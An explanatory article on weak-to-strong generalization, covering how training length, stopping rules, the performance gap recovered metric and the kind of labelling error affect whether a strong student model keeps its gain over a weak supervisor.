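# How training duration affects weak-to-strong generalization

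## The weak-to-strong experiment and how a gain is measured over time

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable model, finetuned on the answers of a less capable one, ends up more accurate than the model it learned from. (Finetuning is further training after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large general body of data.) Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set up the experiment at OpenAI as a stand-in for a future problem in which humans have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check. A small model takes the place of the human supervisor, and a large model takes the place of the system the human would train.

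The gain is surprising because training pushes the large model, the student, to reproduce the supervisor's wrong answers as strongly as its right ones. Longer training should therefore bring the student closer to the supervisor, errors included, and a perfect copy would be exactly as accurate as the supervisor. Any gain depends on the student departing from the supervisor's answers, so the length of training may determine how much of the gain remains.

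Burns and colleagues attribute the gain to pretraining, which has already given the large student model good internal representations of many tasks, so the labels only have to indicate the right one. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment on open models, puts the same idea in Bayesian terms: the labels are stronger evidence for the supervisor's flawed heuristics than for the truth, but the student starts with a higher prior on the truth. If so, the prior should dominate early in training and the evidence later, which would make accuracy rise and then fall. This is an interpretation rather than a measured result, but it is a reason to examine accuracy throughout training and not only at the end.

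### The three training runs

The experiment needs a task whose correct answers the experimenters know and can withhold. Burns and colleagues used 22 datasets of two-way classification questions for their language tasks. They split each dataset in half, keeping related questions in the same half, and then carried out three training runs.

1. They finetuned a small model on the first half with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels.
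2. They finetuned a large model on the second half with the weak labels. This is the strong student.
3. They finetuned another copy of the large model with correct labels. This run gives the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do on the task when nothing is wrong with its supervision.

In the language tasks, the weak labels were probabilities, so the student might learn from "70% yes" rather than just "yes". In a second set of experiments, on chess puzzles, each label was the single move the supervisor gave the highest probability.

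EleutherAI's version of the experiment uses a supervisor with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 8 billion. It divides the data into four parts: correct labels for training the supervisor, weak labels for training the student, a validation set of further weak labels for deciding when to stop the student's training, and a test set with correct labels for scoring all the models. The student's correct labels are used only for scoring, not for training it or deciding when to stop. A human supervising a superhuman model would not have that test set.

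### Performance gap recovered

The usual summary of the result is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Each term is a score against the correct answers on the test set. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct labels.

In a hypothetical case, the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right and the ceiling is 80%, so the gap is 20 points. The student peaks at 72% partway through training and finishes at 68%. Its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 12/20 = 0.6 at the peak and 8/20 = 0.4 at the end. The 4 points of accuracy it loses after the peak are a third of its 12-point gain over the supervisor.

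Within a single run, the supervisor and ceiling accuracies are fixed, so PGR over time has the same shape as the accuracy curve and peaks at the same moment. The rescaling matters when comparing runs, but it can mislead if the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) reports that a student's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 75.20% to 81.50% under the paper's method, while its PGR rose from 7.19% to 120.50%. Those figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 points. With that gap, the four-point fall in the invented case would lower PGR by about 0.7 instead of 0.2. PGR can exceed 100% because the "ceiling" is the score of one particular training run, not a limit on what the model can do.

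Studies also compute PGR from different scores. Burns and colleagues use accuracy, while EleutherAI uses ROC AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks positive examples above negative ones. PGRs are therefore safer to compare within a study than across studies. Wen, Qiu and colleagues still use PGR in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* to grade AI agents that search for better training methods. On a dataset of chat preferences, the agents reached a PGR of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for the best of four earlier methods that two of the researchers had tuned by hand.

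### Memorization and imitation overfitting

Overfitting normally means that a model has learned its training examples so closely that it performs worse on new ones. A student with a flawed supervisor can fail this way, but it can also fail in a way that has little to do with individual examples.

The familiar failure is that a network memorizes wrong labels. In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier on a dataset in which they had flipped 40% of the labels at random. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of the mislabelled images, but later it predicted their wrong labels instead. Random flips follow no pattern, so the network could fit them only one image at a time.

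A weak supervisor's mistakes are different because they depend on the input. For instance, a small model may call a film review positive whenever it contains the word "good". A student can learn this rule from some reviews and apply it to others. In imitation overfitting, the student learns the supervisor's errors as a general pattern, and its accuracy falls even on inputs that neither model has seen. EleutherAI also distinguishes perfect imitation, which has a PGR of 0, from overfitting to individual data points.

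Imitation overfitting does not need repeated examples. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, describe training in which every step uses fresh samples as optimization of the population loss, that is, the average loss over the whole distribution of inputs and not over a particular training set. There is nothing to memorize in such a run, since no example comes round twice. But in the weak-to-strong experiment the population loss itself measures distance from the supervisor. Write q(x) for the probabilities that the supervisor assigns to the possible answers on input x, and p(x) for the student's. The average cross-entropy, which is the standard loss for classification, then splits into two parts:

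average loss = average entropy of q(x) + average KL divergence of p(x) from q(x)

The entropy term does not depend on the student, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the KL divergence. This divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and it is zero only when the two are equal. A student flexible enough to match the supervisor everywhere therefore minimizes the loss by imitating the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues argue that with infinite training data, naively fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. They conclude that accuracy could start to fall before the student finishes its first pass through the data.

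Nakkiran and colleagues also give some evidence that training on repeated examples behaves much like training on fresh ones for a long time. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 images for 100 passes and compared them with copies that saw 5 million different images once. Test errors stayed close until the first group had nearly fitted its training set. Their labels were essentially correct, so the result applies to weak labels only by analogy. If it does apply, a long run on a modest dataset can produce imitation first and then memorization as well.

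A fresh test set is the standard guard against memorization, because memorized labels don't help on new examples. But a student that has learned the supervisor's rule will still imitate its mistakes on new examples. If the test labels come from the weak supervisor, these mistakes count as correct answers, so the student's score rises as its real accuracy falls. Testing against correct labels reveals this decline but doesn't prevent it.

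### What the curves can reveal

An experimenter can plot several quantities during training. The one that matters is ground-truth accuracy on the test set, which requires correct answers. Two others don't require them. Accuracy on the weak labels of the training examples shows how closely the student has fitted its data, including by memorization. Agreement is the share of test inputs on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Because these inputs are outside the training set, agreement doesn't count labels the student has memorized. When weak-label accuracy on the training examples rises well above agreement, the student is memorizing.

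Agreement cannot show whether the student is getting better or worse. On a question with two possible answers, every disagreement is either a correction, where the supervisor was wrong and the student is right, or a new error, where the supervisor was right and the student is wrong. It follows that

student accuracy = supervisor accuracy + corrections − new errors

agreement = 100% − corrections − new errors

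Agreement determines the sum of corrections and new errors, but accuracy depends on their difference. The table shows one possible split for the invented case, per 100 test questions.

| Point in training | Corrections | New errors | Accuracy | Agreement | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak | 18 | 6 | 72% | 76% | 0.6 |
| End of training | 11 | 3 | 68% | 86% | 0.4 |
| Perfect imitation | 0 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 0 |

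Between the peak and the end, the student stops making three errors of its own and takes on seven of the supervisor's. Its agreement with the supervisor rises by ten points while its accuracy falls by four, so an observer without the correct answers would see only steady progress. A student that corrected 3 of the supervisor's errors and added 11 of its own would also reach 86% agreement, but its accuracy would be 52%. Agreement of 86% shows only that the student's accuracy is within 14 points of the supervisor's, above or below.

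Agreement is easier to interpret when we know the supervisor's accuracy. A student that made no mistakes would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor is right, which is 60% of the time in the invented example. If they agree more often than that, the student is repeating some of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues often found agreement noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy. They could also measure agreement on only the questions the supervisor got wrong. This is the most direct measure of imitation, but it requires the correct answers.

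*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Song and Yun, 2025) shows how far a student's accuracy on weak labels can diverge from its accuracy on the true labels. Song and Yun trained small networks on artificial data, with a supervisor that was right 85.1% of the time. In a run with 20,000 weakly labelled examples, the student's test accuracy came close to 100% while its accuracy on the weak training labels was still about the same as the supervisor's accuracy. The student therefore disagreed with its labels roughly where they were wrong. Further training raised its accuracy on the weak labels and lowered its test accuracy.

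A theoretical result for a narrower setting points in the same direction. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves that, for linear models trained with squared loss, unlabelled data cannot determine what a student inherits from a supervisor's errors. In this setting, the missing information is small, and a limited number of correct labels can supply it. The paper addresses which supervisors to use, not when to stop training, so the theorem does not strictly cover training curves, but the obstacle looks the same.

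### Stopping rules and the end of training

An epoch is one pass through the training examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. A run produces a series of checkpoints, and the experimenter has to choose one.

Oracle stopping picks the checkpoint with the highest accuracy against the correct answers. Burns and colleagues call this "cheating" because it uses answers that the experiment is supposed to withhold. It is still useful for measuring how much accuracy a run gained and then lost, though it slightly overstates the peak because the highest of many noisy readings is partly luck. Burns and colleagues warn that their best accuracies may be overstated for this reason.

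Weak-label stopping takes the checkpoint that best predicts weak labels on examples held out from training. EleutherAI used this legitimate method, and so did OpenAI in its language experiments. It should detect memorization, which worsens predictions on held-out examples, but it can't detect imitation, which improves them. On OpenAI's language tasks, it did recover less of the gap than oracle stopping.

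The last checkpoint of a run is a third possible choice. It is easy to confuse with the converged solution, the model reached when training on the stated objective has run to its end. Burns and colleagues trained for at most two epochs on language tasks, five on chess and one on reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies people prefer. Nothing suggests that those students had finished fitting their labels. Oh and colleagues ran their largest experiment for 10,000 epochs to reach convergence. The final accuracy of a run like those of Burns and colleagues is therefore measured at an intermediate point in training, and a longer run might have lowered it.

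How far accuracy falls after its peak matters as much as whether it falls. In the invented case, the gain shrinks but the student still ends eight points above its supervisor, so a better choice of checkpoint would only have made the gain larger. If the student had ended at 60%, there would have been no gain, and at 57% the PGR would have been −0.15. In those cases, there would be a gain only if training stopped early enough. Oh and colleagues saw both outcomes in one setting. With 2,000 examples, their student was still ahead of its supervisor when training finished. With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early on but had dropped to about the supervisor's level by convergence.

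## Accuracy that rises and then falls in OpenAI's 2023 finetuning runs

The accuracy of large language models can also rise and then fall during training. Burns and colleagues scored their students against the correct answers throughout training, and reported in 2023 that some began to lose accuracy before completing one pass through their data. The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in pretraining compute, the amount of calculation used in pretraining. The shape of the accuracy curve depended on how much more compute the student had than its supervisor. This compute gap is different from the gap in the PGR formula, which is a difference in accuracy.

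### How accuracy changed during a run

In the reward-modelling task, each example has a conversation and two possible replies. The student scores each reply separately, and the difference between the two scores gives the probability that people prefer the second one. The supervisor produces its weak labels in the same way. Burns and colleagues trained the student for one epoch in batches of 220 comparisons, without early stopping.

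When the compute gap was small, accuracy typically rose throughout the run. When the gap was large, accuracy often rose at first and then started to drop well before the end of the epoch.

An early drop is hard to attribute to memorization and fits imitation overfitting better, because the student sees each comparison only once. The same reply can appear in several comparisons when a conversation has more than two candidate replies, but this is much weaker repetition than a second pass through the data.

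The initial rise is less surprising. To turn a language model into a reward model, Burns and colleagues replaced its last layer with one that outputs a single score, and copied that layer's starting weights from an arbitrary token (a word or piece of a word) in the model's vocabulary. Those weights carry no information about which replies people like, so the student's first answers should be close to chance. Part of the rise therefore comes from the student learning to express a preference at all. The gap between the student's peak accuracy and its supervisor's accuracy is more informative.

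On the language tasks, students trained for two epochs with a batch size of 32. The paper plots accuracy during training for some of the 22 datasets and reports that it rises and then falls there too. The plots identify the datasets only by number, so readers cannot tell which kinds of question produce the steepest decline. The second epoch also makes the cause of the decline harder to identify, because by then students could be memorizing labels as well as imitating the supervisor.

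The paper has no curves of accuracy during training for chess, where students trained for five epochs on 50,000 puzzles. The models had seen chess games in pretraining and could solve some puzzles before any finetuning. Burns and colleagues found that some strong students with much weaker supervisors ended up less accurate than the same model without finetuning. Accuracy must therefore have fallen overall in those cases, but the comparison does not show whether it rose first.

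The link with the compute gap does not by itself prove that the supervisor's errors cause the decline. A larger gap can mean a larger student, a weaker supervisor or both, and finetuning might damage what a large model learned in pretraining even if the labels are correct. Curves for the same students trained on correct labels would be the best control, but the published curves are for weakly supervised students. There is some indirect evidence against general damage. When Burns and colleagues changed the loss to reward students for confidence in their own answers, the decline on language tasks became much smaller with the same weak labels.

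Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, so the students with the steepest declines in accuracy were not the closest imitators. A large student can lose accuracy late in its run because it starts to copy those errors, yet still repeat fewer of them than a small student whose accuracy never rose far above its supervisor's.

### What oracle stopping recovered

Burns and colleagues measured the size of the decline by comparing oracle stopping with the checkpoints that an experimenter would otherwise have used.

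| Task and model pairs | Oracle stopping compared with | Gain in PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling | Final model | About 5 points |
| Language tasks, all pairs | Final model | 15 points |
| Language tasks, all pairs | Weak-label stopping | 10 points |
| Language tasks, large compute gaps | Weak-label stopping | 15 points |

These are points of PGR, not accuracy. If the supervisor and the ceiling were 20 accuracy points apart, a gain of 15 PGR points would be 3 accuracy points, and a gain of 5 would be 1.

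Across the language tasks, oracle stopping beat the final model by 15 points and beat weak-label stopping by 10. Weak-label stopping must therefore have beaten the final model by about 5 points, although the paper compares medians, so the subtraction is not exact. An experimenter without any correct answers could thus have recovered about a third of the apparent loss. At large compute gaps, weak-label stopping fell further behind oracle stopping, by 15 points, so it performed worst in the situation the experiment is meant to represent, where the student is far more capable than its supervisor.

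In reward modelling, the students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap by the end of training. Another 5 points would increase that by half, but only to about 15%. Stopping at the wrong time therefore explains only a small part of the poor result on this task.

Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by training the student to predict the text of the conversations and replies before finetuning it on the weak labels. This extra training used no labels showing which replies people preferred. It raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 points, even when the ceiling model received the same extra training. Combined with oracle stopping, it brought PGR to about 30–40%. The combined gain was roughly the sum of the two separate gains, which suggests that the extra training did more than delay the decline.

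Much of the gap also remains unexplained on the language tasks. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, median PGR was about 25% under ordinary finetuning. If the 15-point advantage for large compute gaps applied to this pair, the best checkpoint would have reached about 40%, still well short of the ceiling.

### How much of the peak is luck

A simple calculation shows how far noisy evaluations could inflate the best accuracies, and the effect on PGR could be substantial.

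Suppose that a student's accuracy stays completely flat while an experimenter tests 20 checkpoints. Each score has a standard error of 1 point, which is about right for a test of 2,000 questions when accuracy is near 70%. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the average amount by which the best score exceeds the true accuracy is

expected excess = standard error × expected maximum of 20 standard normal draws ≈ 1 × 1.87

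The best checkpoint would therefore look about 1.9 accuracy points better than it is. If the supervisor and ceiling are 20 points apart, a student that never declined would appear to lose 9 PGR points. Testing fewer checkpoints helps only a little, since the excess is 2.2 accuracy points with fifty checkpoints and still 1.2 with five. The gap between supervisor and ceiling matters more, because halving it to 10 points would double the bias to 19 PGR points.

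In practice the errors are not independent, because all the checkpoints answer the same test questions. An easier test raises every checkpoint's score, so noise in the difference between the best and the last comes only from questions they answer differently. If any two checkpoints disagree on 10% of the 2,000 questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(0.10/2,000), or 0.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for independent errors. This would halve the expected excess to about 0.9 accuracy points, or just under 5 PGR points.

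That is about as large as the whole oracle-stopping gain in reward modelling, and about a third of the 15-point gain over the final model on language tasks. The calculation is only illustrative, because the true bias depends on the size of each test, the number of checkpoints and how often their answers change. Averaging over many tasks and model pairs would not remove the bias, because the best score is biased upwards in every run. Adding runs would only give a more precise estimate of a number that is still too high. The error bars on the paper's language results reflect the spread between runs and do not account for this bias.

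The model's true accuracy can also fluctuate, because each batch moves the weights in a slightly different direction. Oracle stopping may then select a checkpoint that really is better on new questions than the last one, but this doesn't necessarily mean accuracy was trending downward. Either kind of fluctuation could produce some of the link with the compute gap. When accuracy levels off early, many more checkpoints have a realistic chance of being the best than when it rises until the end of a run, so the best score is likely to exceed the final one even without a decline.

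Two pieces of evidence still suggest that the decline is real. Burns and colleagues describe accuracy that rises and then starts falling during training, whereas noise around a flat line would not follow that pattern. Weak-label stopping also beats the final model by about 5 points on language tasks. Since this method doesn't use the correct answers to choose a checkpoint, lucky test scores cannot inflate its result.

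The runs with the confidence-based loss give a rough upper limit on the selection bias in oracle stopping. At large compute gaps, oracle stopping beat weak-label stopping by only about 5 points in those runs, compared with 15 under the ordinary loss. The 5-point gap includes any selection bias, so the bias was probably no more than 5 points. If scores were about equally noisy in the ordinary runs, about 10 of the 15 points would be a real difference between the checkpoints. This argument would fail if the confidence-based loss made accuracy much steadier from one checkpoint to the next.

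For reward modelling, the curves are better evidence than the 5-point gain. A future experiment could avoid the bias from lucky test questions by choosing the best checkpoint on one half of the test set and scoring it on the other. It could also repeat each run with the examples in a different order. A peak caused by random fluctuation would shift between runs, while a systematic decline would appear in most of them.

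### Where the runs ended

Despite the decline, most students were still better than their supervisors when training stopped. Burns and colleagues found that final PGR was positive in nearly all of their settings. On language tasks, it was above 20% even with very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students. Chess results were less consistent. PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors but above 40% for some student-supervisor pairs with small compute gaps.

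The runs in the two settings with published curves ended after one or two epochs. If accuracy is still falling when a run ends, we can't tell whether it would have leveled off above the supervisor's accuracy, fallen to it or gone lower. According to the infinite-data argument, a sufficiently flexible student would end up matching its supervisor, but the argument doesn't establish what happens with a finite dataset or how long it takes.

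Later work on simpler models is inconclusive. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a bound in which performance improves at first and then saturates at a level that depends on the noise in the supervisor's labels. The bound requires several conditions, including an informative supervisor, a stable learning rate and pretraining that already points the model towards the task. Such a plateau would look more like the small-gap curves than the large-gap ones. By contrast, Oh and colleagues found that continued training lowered a small network's test accuracy after it had been nearly perfect.

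Stopping after one or two epochs is already a form of early stopping, so oracle stopping measures only the accuracy that students lost before that limit. A much longer run could lose more than the 5 and 15 points gained here, even if selection bias makes those gains too high for the runs that took place.

### Longer training of open models

The OpenAI runs are hard to check directly because the preference data are proprietary and the students were unreleased versions of GPT-4-family models. Later studies of open models support the idea that longer training can reduce accuracy, but their evidence is less detailed because they mostly report accuracy at the end of training.

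Shi and colleagues trained the largest students, Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek 67B, to write out solutions to mathematics problems. They trained each one for two epochs and updated all of its weights. On grade-school problems, Llama recovered only 7.19% of the gap, while DeepSeek recovered 51.39%. They attribute the weak results of ordinary finetuning to overfitting on wrong answers. But we can't tell from the final scores whether a low-scoring student peaked and then declined or never improved much.

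The same experiments do show that wrong labels were holding Llama back. Shi and colleagues asked the supervisor each question ten times and kept only the questions it answered consistently, which raised the student's PGR on grade-school problems to 98.56%. Filtering also shrank the dataset, so two epochs involved fewer updates, and some of the improvement could have come from shorter training. That is unlikely to be the main reason, because the second stage of the method put many of the discarded questions back, with new answers from the improved student, and accuracy rose again, from 80.07% to 81.50% in the best case. Adding the new answers without a consistency check instead lowered accuracy to 78.84%.

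*Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests duration more directly by training students for more epochs. The task was to pick the more harmless of two replies. A Pythia model with 70 million parameters supervised versions with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion, and the smallest GPT-2 model supervised three larger ones. Each student trained on 4,000 weakly labelled comparisons. The main experiments used a single epoch, which the paper describes as a way to avoid overfitting.

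With more epochs, the accuracy of the Pythia and GPT-2 students fell towards that of their supervisors. The largest GPT-2 student, GPT-2-XL, ended up below its supervisor's accuracy of 90.95%. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the larger model's flexibility, which let it overfit the supervisor's labels.

Imitation alone cannot fully explain that last result, since a perfect copy would only have matched the supervisor. Repeated passes through only 4,000 examples could have added new errors through memorization. In OpenAI's reward-modelling runs, by contrast, accuracy fell during the first pass, before any example was repeated. The later experiment reproduces the decline, but the mix of causes may be different.

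The extra epochs did improve the students' calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it answers with 80% confidence. The small supervisors were better calibrated than the larger students, and the students' calibration improved as they moved closer to their supervisors. An experimenter who chose a checkpoint by calibration could therefore favour longer training even as accuracy declined.

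The tasks were easy and the supervisors were capable. The GPT-2 supervisor was right on 90.95% of the test comparisons and the Pythia supervisor on 92.45%, so even a perfect student could have gained only about 9 points over the first or 8 over the second. With 4,000 test comparisons, each accuracy has a standard error of a little under half a point, so small differences between students mean little. The result is persuasive because of the trend across several students.

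The compute gaps were also much smaller than OpenAI's largest ones, since the biggest Pythia student had only about 14 times as many parameters as its supervisor. OpenAI's students with small compute gaps were typically still improving when their runs ended. Given Yao and colleagues' results, some of those students may not have reached their peak, and a larger gap may make the decline start earlier rather than determine whether it happens. Testing this would require finetuning the same students with the same supervisors for many epochs and measuring their accuracy throughout.

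## How the kind of labelling error changes the course of training

When a student's accuracy starts to fall depends on the kind of labelling error, as well as on the compute gap and the number of epochs. Two supervisors can both be right on 70% of questions and still make very different mistakes, some much easier to learn than others. Burns and colleagues tested this by keeping label accuracy fixed and changing only which labels were wrong.

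### Six sets of labels with the same accuracy

One set of labels came from a real weak model, as in the main experiments. For the other five sets, the researchers flipped just enough of the correct answers to match the weak model's error rate.

| Set of labels | Which labels are wrong |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | Those the small model gets wrong |
| Random | A random selection |
| Longest prompts | Those on the examples with the most characters |
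| Shortest prompts | Those on the examples with the fewest characters |
| Strong model unconfident | Those where the ceiling model is least confident |
| Strong model confidently correct | Those the ceiling model gets right with the most confidence |

All six sets have the same supervisor accuracy and the same ceiling, so any difference in PGR has to come from something other than label accuracy. Burns and colleagues found that generalization varied widely.

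On three datasets, they also tracked agreement between the student and its labels during training. With labels from a real weak model, the student often generalized at first and then learned the weak model's errors. It learned the errors on the longest prompts much faster. With randomly flipped labels, generalization often improved throughout the run.

A likely reason is how the errors are spread over the inputs. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the flips are random, about 70% of the labels in any large group of similar examples are still right, so the correct answer remains the best prediction for the group. If the flips fall on the longest prompts, every prompt above a certain length has a wrong label. A student can then fit every label by giving the opposite of the correct answer whenever the prompt is long, and length is easy to detect. A weak model's errors probably fall between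 these cases, since they depend on the input but follow a more complicated rule. This explanation is an inference, because the experiment did not measure how hard each pattern is to learn.

The argument that unlimited data leads to perfect imitation also doesn't apply to random flips, because it assumes that the student can predict the labels from the inputs. When 30% of the labels are flipped purely by chance, the student does best on fresh data by giving the correct answer a probability of 70% every time, so the answer it rates most likely is always right.

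The curves plot agreement, which normally cannot show whether accuracy is rising or falling. Random flips are an exception. If the flip rate is e and the student's accuracy is s, then on new two-way questions

agreement = s(1 − e) + (1 − s)e = e + (1 − 2e)s

With e = 0.3, agreement rises from 50% for a student that guesses to 70% for a perfect student, so rising agreement means rising accuracy. No such formula holds for the other labels, so the evidence that a real supervisor's errors eventually lower accuracy comes mainly from the accuracy curves in the main experiments.

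Random label flips can still harm a model that trains for longer. The image classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained eventually memorized the flipped labels, whereas OpenAI's student language models trained for only two epochs. The comparison between labels is also imperfect, because the weak model's labels were probabilities and the flipped ones were presumably single classes. Burns and colleagues warn that random noise is a poor substitute for human error, however well students generalize from it.

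### When the student can reproduce its supervisor exactly

A simpler experiment guarantees that the student can copy the supervisor's errors. It uses linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. Burns and colleagues took the activations of a mid-sized GPT-4-family model on SciQ, a dataset of science questions. They gave the weak supervisor only the first few features and gave the student all of them, so the student could match any supervisor exactly by putting zero weight on the extra features.

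The supervisor trained on 10,000 examples with correct labels and then labelled the remaining 13,000 for the student. The student was hardly more accurate than the supervisor. On test questions, the two agreed much more often than the supervisor was right, so the student had learned many, but not all, of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the limited data and a light penalty on large weights.

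When the supervisor's labels were replaced with randomly flipped ones of the same accuracy, the student became much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, random flips were added to the labels of a supervisor with 300 features. The student roughly matched that supervisor's accuracy without the added flips, because it averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

Adding noise on purpose therefore does not fix systematic errors. When Burns and colleagues tried this while finetuning whole models, the students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but did not end up more accurate.

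Li and Cai give a mathematical version of the same distinction for linear models with squared loss. They divide the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it cannot. For a student that fits its labels as closely as its features allow,

supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

where each term is a mean squared error and A is the error the student would have with correct labels. In their example, the supervisors have an average error of 5 in two different cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the larger part of the supervisors' error lies outside what the student can represent. In the SciQ experiment, the student has every feature that the supervisor has, so a student of this kind would reproduce the supervisor and gain nothing. The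 probes used a different loss, so the match is only approximate.

The probe experiment compares fitted classifiers and contains no training curve. The probes use logistic regression, which has a single best solution for a given dataset and penalty, and the fitting software is designed to find that solution directly. The result is therefore best read as describing the converged solution. It shows how little gain may remain at the end of training when the errors are easy to represent, but not how accurate the student might have been earlier in training.

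Burns and colleagues tested an extreme version of this idea with full language models. They added the weak model's label to the end of every prompt, in the form "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student only had to copy one word to fit the weak labels. Average PGR was 0.002 ± 0.003, compared with about 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence-based loss averaged 0.046 ± 0.108, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. It still produced gains on several tasks, but its average can't be distinguished from zero.

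These are final scores, so accuracy could have peaked briefly before the student found the shortcut. But if a student learns to copy first, there may be no early gain for a stopping rule to preserve. Burns and colleagues raise this as a concern about future models, which will have been trained on huge amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting human mistakes. Their own student models had no comparable training in predicting the mistakes of small language models.

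### Larger students agree less but decline more

The prompt experiment made copying the supervisor artificially easy. In the ordinary experiments, larger students were worse at copying, and agreed with the supervisor less often than smaller students did on language tasks, chess and reward modelling. The trend was especially strong on questions the supervisor got wrong, and it persisted when Burns and colleagues measured cross-entropy instead of counting matching answers. Early stopping cannot explain the trend, because the chess and reward-modelling runs did not use it.

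The size of the effect varies between studies. In *Explanation, Debate, Align* (2024), which tested other ways of training the student, agreement under ordinary finetuning fell only from 0.90 to 0.87 across the range of student sizes. But difficulty in copying another model is not peculiar to weak supervision. Experiments in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021) found that students often fail to match their teachers' predictions even when they have the capacity to do so. (Knowledge distillation is training one model on another's outputs, usually with a teacher at least as capable as the student.)

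These results seem to conflict with the accuracy curves. Large students copy fewer errors, yet accuracy declines during training only when the compute gap is large. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may struggle to fit a smaller model's errors when data are limited. That would explain the low agreement but not the decline.

The agreement trend and the decline can both be true, because the trend compares finished students of different sizes, while the decline compares a student with its earlier checkpoints. Small students may also be learning the supervisor's errors without any visible decline, because they are still improving in other ways. As a hypothetical example, suppose that late in training a small and a large student each pick up 4 more of the supervisor's errors per 100 questions. The small student also stops making 6 of its own errors, so its accuracy rises by 2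 points. The large student has almost none of its own errors left to fix and stops making only 1, so its accuracy falls by 3 points. A decline therefore requires both a growing number of copied errors and little remaining room for other improvement.

Some evidence also suggests that low agreement reflects limited training more than a lasting inability to copy. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) compares students trained on between 8 and 512 billion tokens of text. Students larger than their teacher outperformed it only when data was limited. With enough data, their loss rose again and eventually matched the teacher's. This fits with large students learning the task first and the supervisor's particular errors much later. However, the experiment measured how well models predict text, and it varied the amount of data instead of following one student through a finetuning run.

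None of this explains why a network would learn the two things in that order. Oh and colleagues address that question by analysing gradient descent in small networks. Measuring the share of the supervisor's errors that each student repeats at every checkpoint would help test the reconciliation. If it is right, that share should rise in large students after the accuracy peak but stay below the share in small ones.

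### Errors that two models share without imitation

A student can repeat its supervisor's mistake without having learned it from the supervisor. Some questions are hard for every model, and models that share pretraining data and architecture may get the same questions wrong. Even two models trained separately on correct labels would make some of the same errors.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often existing models make the same errors. On one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs of models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models with the same architecture or similar sizes had more errors in common.

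The percentages do not apply to OpenAI's language tasks, which have only two possible answers, so two models that are both wrong always agree. The relevant measure there is how often both are wrong on the same question. But the finding about size and architecture suggests another explanation for the agreement trend. A student only slightly larger than its supervisor, and from the same family, would probably repeat many of the supervisor's errors even after training on correct labels. A much larger student would repeat fewer because it is better at the task. Agreement would then fall with student size even if larger students were no worse at imitation.

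To separate the two causes, we need to know how many of the supervisor's errors the same strong model also makes when trained on correct labels. The figures in the next table are invented.

| Share of the supervisor's errors repeated | Small student | Large student |
|---|---|---|
| After training on weak labels | 75% | 45% |
| After training on correct labels | 70% | 15% |
| Difference | 5 points | 30 points |

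The large student repeats fewer errors than the small one, but the weak labels account for six times as many percentage points of its repetition. If the real figures were similar, the agreement results would not conflict with the accuracy curves. Burns and colleagues plotted agreement for weakly supervised students but not for the ceiling models, so their results don't show whether this is the case.

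The closest available measurement comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They paired four supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters with three students of 7 to 9 billion, and trained each pair on 15 of the language tasks. They sorted the test questions by whether the supervisor and the ceiling model (the same strong model trained on correct labels) had answered correctly. When the supervisor was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time and repeated the supervisor's error the other 28.1%.

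Imitation is the obvious explanation for that 28.1%, but the figure could overstate or understate its effect. Some of it may be ordinary variation, since a second ceiling model trained on the examples in a different order would also miss some of these questions. But Goel and colleagues used the confidence-based loss, which reduces imitation, so ordinary finetuning might give a higher figure. The weak labels also helped on some questions. Where the supervisor was right and the ceiling model was wrong, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so simply suppressing imitation would lose some correct answers too.

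Those scores were measured after training, but explaining the decline requires knowing what changes during training. In research on distillation, *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a student's agreement with its teacher minus a baseline, which is the teacher's agreement with a student trained without it on the same amount of data. Computing this difference at each checkpoint, only on questions the supervisor got wrong, would show when the student begins to imitate the supervisor.

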